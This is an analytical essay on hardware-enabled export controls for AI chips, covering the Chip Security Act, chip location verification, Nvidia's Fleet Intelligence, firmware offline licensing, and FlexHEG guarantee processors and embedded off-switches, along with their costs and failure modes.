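The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement, which would give Commerce one year to ensure that exported chips are secured by a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern", as far as practicable. Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments.

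The change from verifying location to verifying diversion closely follows the distinction in the IAPS paper. Location estimates will often be wrong by hundreds of kilometers, but they can still show that a chip is not in China. Because the March version requires less precision, errors in the estimates would probably discredit it less.

The March version keeps the choice of methods. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to one of them, "periodic" on-site audits, because an operator might anticipate an audit and move the evidence. Shavit's scheme for usage logs avoids this problem by selecting chips at random. The objection is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations by ordering inspections at short notice. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long and suspects that industry lobbying extended them.

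By December 2026 the bill was close to passage as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed and that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the bill. Enactment looked likely, since Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century, but the leaders had not yet released the package, so the final wording was unknown.

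Two other measures were being considered alongside the Chip Security Act. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. Tagging is a modest technical aim, but foreign buyers will encounter it as part of a package that would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

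### CSET's assessment and the question of cost

CSET published the most thorough assessment of the idea in September 2026. Its researchers compared delay-based checks with other ways of locating a chip, inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and in-person visits, and judged them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They rated a centralized system of delay-based checks highest, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. They also rated in-person visits well, but these cost more as the number of chips grows.

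The case against using video to verify a chip's location has grown stronger. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an operator could stage a video tour or generate the footage with AI. A timing measurement relies on a physical limit, the speed of light, but the verifier still has to trust the key that signed the reply.

CSET calls the cost of a location system "feasible but non-trivial". Two years earlier, IAPS had estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is very little for an industry where one large data center costs billions. The assessments probably differ partly because the IAPS figure covers software and servers, while the system CSET prefers includes inspectors who investigate leads. In the earlier example with 1,100 failures, one $5,000 visit for every ten failed chips would add about $550,000 per round of checks.

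The CSET researchers concluded that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but thought the debate had paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Voltgrid News, reporting the findings, notes that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Such spoofing matters less if a check only produces leads than if it decides whether a customer receives its next shipment.

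CSET recommends a trial period in which each company would choose its own method. This protects credibility because regulators can drop a method that fails without having declared it the national standard. However, smugglers can look for the company with the weakest method. After the trial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, could mandate the methods that worked or continue to let companies choose.

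CSET also wants one entity to know where each chip is supposed to be and to report when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. Otherwise a compliant buyer could resell a chip to a careless one, leaving nobody responsible for it. Like CSET's advice, the March 2026 text allows a choice of methods, but its one-year deadline leaves limited time for a trial.

### Industry's objections and Nvidia's private view

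The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, opposed the bill and doubted that its tracking requirements were feasible. In November 2026, however, Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsored the bill in the House, said Nvidia had privately told him that the requirements were technically doable. His account comes from Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

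According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia said its chips could already gather the necessary data, although the company resisted endorsing the bill. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100 chips. These reports make it hard to argue that companies cannot build the feature. However, neither Foster's account nor a demonstration with a cooperative operator shows whether it would withstand a determined smuggler.

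Critics also warn that tracking could enable surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund answers that companies, not the government, would show that their chips remain in authorized places, and that firms with offline data centers could use audits instead. Its reply about offline sites is convincing, but its reply about surveillance is less so because the 2025 text lets Commerce verify ownership and location in whatever manner it considers appropriate and keep the resulting record. A buyer worried about the American government would want limits on that record, such as who may see it and how long Commerce may keep it.

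Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Southeast Asia. Rudometkin supported measures against smuggling but worried that the new American rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks and end up "vilifying an entire region".

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 without waiting for the law. The free software helps customers locate their chips, monitor their condition and check their integrity with cryptography. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. Fleet Intelligence is also an open-source project, so outsiders can inspect the published code.

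On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. The data would support audits by BIS, and Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both the requirement and a new compliance chief, who will answer to Huang and the board.

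According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's announcement did not give a start date, name the chip models covered, or explain what happens to operators that decline. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive the data outside audits. That last omission may matter more to an operator than the accuracy of the measurements.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a total that includes other makers' products. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has said that the signed reports Fleet Intelligence relies on are available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200s in Hong Kong belong to the older Hopper generation, which has a signed identity for confidential computing but apparently would not get one through this tool.

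Sellers have so far responded pragmatically. Rudometkin called the new rules "another hurdle" but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar bargain, in which cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. Adoption on these terms is little evidence of trust, because a company that needs Nvidia's chips will install software it dislikes. It may also look for another supplier when it can.

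### China and the H20

Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case of lost confidence in a location check, although Nvidia says the chip had none. The H20 is a less powerful processor that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export rules. The US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025, which stopped sales, and then agreed in July to let them resume.

Meanwhile, Washington had begun to debate chip tracking publicly. Cotton had introduced his bill, and the Tom's Hardware article *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reported that officials were considering delay-based checks. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that tracking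 and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips was already mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In August it also argued against adding such features at all, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted by the CAIS Action Fund). The denial covered chips already on sale, but the Chinese regulator was also suspicious of what the United States might require next, and Nvidia could not rule out that Congress would require such features.

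Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, even though Washington had reopened the market by then.

Fear of tracking does not explain the whole drop. Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and the American licensing dispute had already shown Chinese buyers that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Beijing may therefore have found a security accusation convenient whether or not it believed it. Still, the episode is evidence that a proposed location check can provide a plausible reason to reject a product, and that a denial from the manufacturer may not remove that reason.

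Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's hardware. Crawford cites reports that several large internet firms had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200 chips by late 2026, even though Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The government had therefore lost more confidence in the chips than the companies that would run them. This may make little difference to export sales, because a government can block purchases that its companies want to make.

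### Losing trust before a flaw appears

Buyers can evidently distrust a feature as narrow as a location check before anyone finds a fault in it, or even before it exists. Keeping the feature narrow limits what it can do today, but buyers can still expect the next version to do more, and much of the distrust in the H20 case was about that next version.

Advocates have given buyers some reason to expect this. The IAPS paper stresses that its checks would let owners make verifiable claims about their chips without invasive monitoring, but it suggests that regulators could later use location data to throttle chips or to lock them to a region, as printer makers do with ink cartridges. The 2025 bill puts location verification ahead of a study of workload verification. Fleet Intelligence went from an optional tool in 2025 to an announced requirement for foreign neoclouds in 2026. Each of these steps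 may be reasonable, but a suspicious buyer can look at them together and expect another.

This weakens one common argument for starting small. A location check stops no work and its timing rules are easy to correct, so it would be a safe first step if buyers judged it only by what it does. But buyers who also judge it by the controls likely to follow may treat it almost as warily as an ambitious control. Chinese officials combined tracking and remote shutdown in one accusation, although a delay-based check cannot shut anything down.

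On the other hand, an enforced limit would have given the Chinese regulator a stronger complaint. Nvidia could deny having a kill switch, but if the H20 had contained one for export enforcement, the company would have had to ask Chinese customers to trust whoever controlled it. A reporting feature can also be combined with safeguards that make the fear less plausible, such as software that buyers can inspect, third-party servers, and a law that limits the claim to diversion. The March 2026 text already includes that limit.

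This distrust also depends on the buyer. Companies in allied countries mostly complain about paperwork and delay, and a check that secured them faster licenses might make American chips more attractive. China's government sees a rival's security agency behind the same software. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objection in July 2026, when the Chip Security Act and the two other measures were moving into the defense bill. Better measurements are unlikely to change that view, because China's government objects to American control of the technology. The neoclouds' response is harder to predict. They include firms with customers on both sides of the rivalry, and Nvidia has not yet told them when the requirement begins or what happens if they refuse it.

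## Offline licensing delivered by firmware

Unlike a location check, which can only show that a chip has gone missing, an offline license can stop people from using it, because the chip stops working when the license runs out. CNAS and RAND, two American research organizations, both proposed offline licensing for AI chips in January 2024. RAND's proposal appeared in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six coauthors. They were looking for features that might justify exempting some chips from export controls, since a chip that needs regular permission to work is less useful to a smuggler.

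A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could. The manufacturer could deliver it to suitable chips as a firmware update, with no new hardware.

### How the license works

O'Gara and colleagues divide the RAND design into three parts: a license that grants an amount of computing, a meter that counts what the chip uses, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when it has no valid license. Petrie's license is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows, the ID of one chip, and the license's own ID. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware uses the matching public key to detect forged or altered licenses.

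1. When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then searches its memory for an unused license.
2. It accepts a license only if the signature is valid, the chip ID is its own, the allowance is reasonable, and the license ID is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the license ID in secure memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing until the operator supplies one.

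Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second a little under six days.

An operator of offline chips could email the chips' IDs to the regulator and load the licenses by hand. Nvidia already licenses some of its software in a similar way, where customers with disconnected sites download licenses from a portal and upload them to a local server.

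The RAND paper discusses several things a meter could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count tracks how long the chip has been in use. He wanted only to switch chips on or off, so he expected his design to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognize a particular kind of work.

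The rising license ID prevents an operator from reusing an old license, provided that the operator cannot erase the chip's record of which licenses it has used. A similar mechanism, called a ratchet, prevents the reuse of old firmware. It stores the lowest firmware version number that the chip will accept, and that number can only go up. Without the ratchet, an operator could reinstall firmware from before licensing began.

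When a license expires, Petrie's chip stops computing altogether, while the chip in the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, falls to 1% of its normal performance. A job that normally takes 30 days would then take more than eight years, but an operator might still be able to save work and find out what went wrong.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) presents what it calls the first concrete designs for slowing an AI chip on command. It tested ten ways of restricting a chip's memory system and found four that slowed AI work greatly, including reducing the size and bandwidth of a cache shared by the chip's processing units. The designs require changes to the silicon, so a firmware update could not add them to chips already in use.

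### What Petrie's version needs, and what he concedes

Petrie lists two hardware features as essential. The chip must verify its firmware and block old versions, and it must have permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. He also recommends attestation of the ratchet and of license use, several meters that check one another, and packaging that shows signs of tampering.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the chip has both essential features, but could not tell how much of its secure memory was free. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that in the best case chips could be running it within a year. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years.

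Petrie made that estimate in 2024. In 2026, Ansari still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, although he considered attestation-based licensing near-term if it used the security features of existing commercial chips. The estimates are compatible because Petrie's estimate of a year is for an imperfect design, while Ansari's stricter rating is for one that could resist a government with physical access to the chips.

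Petrie acknowledges that his design does not protect against physical attacks on the meter or on the circuits that halt the chip. He hoped that such attacks would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The later TEE.Fail attack needed only cheap equipment, which casts some doubt on his assumption about cost, although it targeted different hardware. The difficulty of repeating an attack may be the better defense, since a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to modify each one without breaking it.

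Chips already sold pose another problem, because their owners would gain nothing from the update and might refuse it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition for keeping the warranty or for easier approval of future purchases. None of these measures would persuade an owner who has smuggled chips.

### What 30 days of use adds up to

A license puts a ceiling on computing. Consider a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a 30-day license allows at most

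10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

Over one 30-day license, 10,000 chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations. They would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 on the twelfth day. During their fourth license, they would reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked.

The operator could spend the 2.6 × 10^25 operations on one training run that regulators would want to know about, or on 2,600 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each for unrelated customers. Every chip would use the same number of clock cycles either way, and the licenses would run out on the same day.

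Smaller licenses would not solve this. To keep 10,000 chips below 10^25 operations in a month, the regulator would have to license each chip for fewer than 12 days out of 30, leaving honest operators' chips idle for more than half the month. A developer could also save a half-trained model and resume training when the next licenses arrived. To distinguish one large run from many small jobs, the regulator needs a record of the work, such as the weight fingerprints Shavit proposed, or a limit on which chips may connect to one another.

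The ceiling can still identify operators with too few chips to reach 10^25 operations in a year. One chip running all year can do about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, so reaching 10^25 would take more than 300 chips. A regulator could leave smaller operators alone without seeing any of their work, provided that they did not pool their chips.

The figures also depend on the kind of arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but Petrie's meter would count the cycles the same way for both. A regulator converting cycles to operations would have to assume the fastest mode.

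### How long a license should last

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" that governments could use to halt dangerous AI development, but the pause would take effect slowly. If the regulator stopped issuing 30-day licenses, and the existing ones expired on dates spread evenly over the month, the average chip would have 15 days left. The 10,000 chips in the example could perform another 1.3 × 10^25 operations before the last one stopped, enough for a training run above the EU threshold.

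One-day licenses would let the pause take effect much sooner, but they might use up the chip's memory for recording licenses. Petrie prefers to record used licenses in tiny fuses, each of which the chip can burn only once. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, 60 fuses would last five years with monthly licenses but only two months with daily ones.

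Restarts would use up the fuses faster. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its current license whenever it powers off. An operator who restarted each chip twice a month for maintenance would use two licenses a month, so 60 fuses would last two and a half years.

In Petrie's alternative, the chip keeps no record. Each time it starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a permission for that request alone. This uses no fuses, but an operator restarting a data center after a power cut would need thousands of new permissions before any work could resume.

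Petrie's design allows operators to keep several licenses in reserve in case the regulator has an outage. But a dishonest operator could use the same reserve to keep running through a pause. He suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. This limits hoarding, but any reserve that covers a long outage would also delay a pause by the same amount of time.

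### Intel On Demand

Intel sold a licensing system with many of the same parts. According to Ansari, the RAND paper cited it, under the name Intel On Demand, as evidence that such licensing was commercially viable.

Intel announced the program in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. These chips contained accelerators, circuits that speed up tasks such as moving or encrypting data. On some models the accelerators stayed off until the customer bought a license. Intel offered a one-time activation, either at the factory or after purchase, and a plan that charged by use.

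The licenses resembled Petrie's in detail. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs*, a support page for servers with these processors, shows that a server could reject a license because it named a different processor, the processor already had it, or the processor had run out of memory for licenses. Petrie's design would have to handle all three problems on AI chips.

Customers objected to the program because the circuits were already inside processors they had bought, so Intel seemed to be charging twice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel archived the program's public code on November 10, 2025, and has removed many of the related pages from its website, TechSpot reported. The next generation, Xeon 6, does not have the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. TechRadar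 reported that Intel had tried a similar scheme about 15 years earlier, selling codes that unlocked features of a single desktop processor, and had soon withdrawn it.

On Demand is good evidence that a chipmaker can build per-chip licenses and meters into a mass-market product, but not that buyers will accept them. The reports attribute its end to unpopularity rather than a security flaw, so a licensing system can work and still not get a successor.

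AI licensing would differ from Intel On Demand in ways that could help or hurt it. Intel's customers paid for something they felt they already owned, while a license that made an export possible would give some buyers a chip they could not otherwise have. But an On Demand license controlled only optional extras, whereas an AI chip under Petrie's design would not work at all without a license.

### When a signing key leaks

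Petrie's system depends on two private keys. The regulator uses one to sign licenses, and the chip manufacturer uses the other to sign firmware.

If the license key leaked, whoever had it could issue licenses that chips would accept as genuine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names this kind of forgery as a major risk. Smuggled chips could run indefinitely, and the regulator's records would look normal because the smuggler would no longer apply for licenses. A usage log that misses some of a chip's work would also mislead the regulator, but one stolen key could affect every chip in the system.

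This failure is repairable because Petrie puts the regulator's public key in the firmware. The manufacturer could release an update with a new public key and raise the ratchet so that the old version would no longer run. O'Gara and colleagues, by contrast, describe storing the public key in memory that nobody can modify, which would make it harder for both an attacker and the regulator to replace. License checks built into the die may have the same drawback if the key is part of the circuit.

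If the updated firmware trusted only the new key, it would reject every license that honest operators had in reserve. The regulator would therefore have to deliver new licenses along with the update. Otherwise, compliant chips would halt while the forger, who had no reason to install the update, kept operating.

A leak of the manufacturer's key would be worse. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for hardware that holds valuable AI models, explains that firmware implements the chip's other security mechanisms. Someone with the key could sign firmware that removes the license check and disables attestation, so the chip's reports about itself could no longer be trusted. The standard requires chips to verify firmware with keys embedded at manufacture, which an ordinary update cannot change. The H100's security controller supports key revocation, according to the product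 brief that Petrie quotes, but revocation helps only if the chip already holds a replacement key and the operator cooperates.

This danger exists today, since Nvidia already signs the firmware of its chips. Licensing would raise the value of the key to a thief.

Petrie suggests dividing the power to issue licenses, for example by requiring signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators. The number of signatures required greatly affects reliability. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 1% chance of being unable to sign when a batch of licenses is due. If all three must sign, about 3% of batches will be late. If any two are enough, only 0.03% will be late, and a thief would still need two keys. Requiring every signature protects best against forgery, but it lets any one government or broken server stop the chips.

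### When a renewal fails

Chips can also stop without any attack. A clerk might enter the wrong chip IDs, a server might fail over a holiday, or a government might delay licenses during an unrelated trade dispute. If 99.9% of monthly renewals succeeded, about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would halt each month, or more than three a day. Large training runs depend on many chips working in step, so one halted chip can interrupt the work of thousands. O'Gara and colleagues list managing licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

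A usage log with the same error rate would cause much less trouble. If one log in a thousand were corrupt, the chips would keep running, and the operator could explain the gap to an inspector weeks later. With a faulty license, the operator bears the loss before it can dispute the error. A license's great advantage over a log is that it acts against a dishonest operator without waiting for an inspector, but this automatic response also harms an honest operator when the license is faulty.

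Licensing therefore falls between minimal attestation and ambitious on-chip controls. Its rule is simple, but a fault in it can halt a data center, just as a fault in a workload limit can, so operators would have to judge the reliability of both in the same way.

### Which faults firmware could repair

| Fault | Effect on working chips | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A usage log misses some work | None | Firmware can fix future logs but cannot recover lost entries |
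| The license meter counts too fast | They halt early | Firmware |
| The license meter counts too slowly | They run longer than allowed | Firmware, if the operator installs it |
| A renewal fails | They halt or slow down | A new license, with no change to the chip |
| The license-signing key leaks | None until the regulator replaces the key | Firmware, if the public key is stored there and the operator installs the update |
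| The firmware-signing key leaks | They may run altered firmware | Key revocation, if the chip supports it and holds a replacement; otherwise new hardware |
| An operator physically bypasses the meter | They run without limit | New hardware |

Firmware updates work best against faults that hurt the operator, because the operator will install the fix as soon as it is available. For faults that help the operator, such as a meter that undercounts usage, the regulator could refuse new licenses to any chip that had not attested to running the current version. This would put pressure on operators who needed new licenses, unless they could forge them.

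The ratchet prevents operators from returning to old firmware, including the last version that worked. If an update wrongly halted chips and had already raised the ratchet, operators would have to wait for the next release, which might take a month or two. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for 30 days would lose about $14 million in rent. The manufacturer could instead release the update first and raise the ratchet a few weeks later, once operators had tested it. But during those weeks, anyone who preferred the version without licensing could go back to it.

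A halted chip must also still be able to accept a correction. Petrie's design helps because the chip starts and verifies its firmware before it checks for a license. A design that cut power to essential circuits when the license expired might lock out the engineers as well as the operator.

Petrie argues for starting with firmware partly because the licenses and the approval process could stay the same when stronger hardware arrived. Regulators would learn how to issue millions of licenses before the chips became hard to change. He also proposes outside testing and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately, which would address the worry that flaws go unnoticed in a system only its owners can examine. A regulator could go further and run the first version with the halt switched off, so that a failed renewal produced a warning instead of a shutdown. During that period the license would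 only log usage and smugglers could ignore it, but operators would learn how often it would have halted their chips by mistake.

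## Flexible hardware guarantees and embedded off-switches

An offline license cannot distinguish one large training run from thousands of small jobs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for chips that could. Each AI chip would have a second processor that monitors its work, adds up the work done across the whole cluster, and can halt a job that breaks a rule. Several governments would jointly set the rules.

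The idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees came from the researcher David Dalrymple. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already contains the main parts: a "compliance processor" that instructions must pass through before the AI chip can run them, and firmware that several parties renew with their signatures. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the use of the devices between states. James Petrie also designed the firmware license and the embedded off-switch.

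### The guarantee processor and the sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data center, where it can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. It controls the only route to the chip, so the operator cannot send the chip any work without the guarantee processor reading it. The interlock also treats the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's designer would not have to reveal much about its internal workings.

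The guarantee processor can be much less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the computing power of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. It would recompute random samples of the chip's work and check that the results agree. A processor this simple could have an open-source design that outsiders can inspect, without exposing the main chip's trade secrets.

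It would also encrypt the data leaving the chip, which takes more work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would require about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. Petrie and Aarne would tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in data center costs in ordinary use, or 5% if a regulation required it. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

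The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor sit inside a sealed enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one uses sensors to detect the intrusion, then erases the secret keys and, if the designers choose, permanently disables the chip. These sensors are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

Heat and repairs make the enclosure hard to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must release heat while keeping tools out. Chips also fail often in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians normally replace failed parts, but they could not safely open a sealed enclosure. Designers could seal in a few spare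 chips, which would raise the cost.

### A cap on training, from agreement to enforcement

Suppose three governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under FlexHEG, the agreement would take effect as follows.

1. Engineers turn the cap into a program for the guarantee processor. Each government reviews the program and signs it with its private key.
2. Operators install the program as a firmware update. The guarantee processor has held the governments' public keys since assembly, and it accepts the update only if all three signatures are valid.
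3. Before a training run, the operator declares which chips will send data to which others. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys accordingly, so that only the declared chips can read the data.
4. Each chip restarts to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets the operation count to zero.
5. During the run, all data passing between chips carries a record of the operations that may have contributed to it.
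6. If the next step would take the total for a result past 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks that step.
7. If the run ends below the cap, the guarantee processor signs a certificate saying so. The certificate does not have to reveal the exact count or anything about the model's design.

Thousands of small, unrelated jobs would come nowhere near this cap, because they exchange no data and their counts stay separate.

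The records in step 5 must not count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate figure for every chip that contributed and, when a new record arrives, keeps the higher figure for each chip. A's record then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. For a cluster of a million chips, the record would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

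A developer could try to cheat by stopping training just below the cap, saving the half-trained model, and disguising it as training data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect large amounts of outside data and sign a fingerprint of what it approved. Alternatively, the guarantee processors could refuse such data until its fingerprint was three months old. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten runs with a three-month wait between each, or more than two years. Honest developers with fresh data would face the same wait unless an auditor approved the data.

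It would be harder to stop a developer from training ten smaller networks separately, keeping each below the cap, and combining them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable network. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips could not easily detect this, although they expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large model. They suggest requiring developers to report basic facts about their training runs so a regulator could look for groups of similar runs.

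### How several governments would approve a rule

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as approvers and must all sign every change. This prevents any one of them from imposing a rule on the others, but also means that no rule can be stricter than the least worried approver will accept.

States could instead vote on changes. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state with four could block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block changes alone, so in practice any change would need the approval of each of them.

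Operators might ignore an update that tightened the rules, so each version expires after a set time, such as three months. The guarantee processor then locks the chip until the operator installs a current version. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that engineers could quickly replace any that had bugs.

If the governments failed to agree on the next version in time, however, every chip under the agreement would lock. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current version, but they see problems with requiring any particular number of them. If one approver could grant an extension alone, it could publicly sign a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. If an extension required two approvers out of three, any two could refuse to sign until the third met their demands.

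A possible remedy for secret extensions is to keep each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

A deadlock would also do less harm if expired chips switched to permanent baseline rules instead of locking. These rules might allow any work on a small cluster, or the use of models that the approvers had already judged safe. But engineers could not reliably force operators to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip.

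### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie gives up flexible rules and focuses on making one simple rule very hard to remove: a chip works only while it has permission. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a small but essential task, such as directing data left or right.

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and generates a long random number.
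2. The operator sends these numbers to the authorizer, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. The allowance falls by one each time the block performs its task. At zero, the block stops.

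The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100, the calculation is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Petrie's figure is therefore correct as a share of transistors, but it leaves out the work of fitting 10,000 extra circuits around the chip's existing ones, which he concedes could complicate the physical design.

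To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, then repeat this for each additional chip. Petrie would use several kinds of block on each chip so that one mathematical breakthrough or design error would not defeat them all. His main aim is to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal.

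Using many blocks also creates work for honest users. Each block needs its own license, so a data center with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion signatures at every renewal. The random numbers alone would take up 16 gigabytes. Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip implies fewer than 1,000 blocks. He acknowledges that operators of isolated data centers may worry about sending out even that much, since the data could conceal stolen secrets.

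Having many blocks could also make the chip less reliable. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, and the chip needs all 10,000 to work. About 1% would then fail each year, or 1,000 in a data center with 100,000 chips. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but he expects chipmakers to control the risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

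Like the firmware license, an embedded off-switch controls only how much a chip is used, although Petrie suggests that later versions could authorize particular models or workloads. Ansari considers a guarantee processor easier to protect physically because everything important is inside one enclosure, but that also makes the processor a single point of failure. The off-switch has no common enclosure for its security blocks and relies on having many of them. Ansari favors the guarantee processor for uses that need high assurance.

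### What engineers have built

Engineers have tested some parts of on-chip controls, though Ansari's April 2026 assessment of on-chip metering cited an absence of working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype that uses existing confidential computing hardware to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

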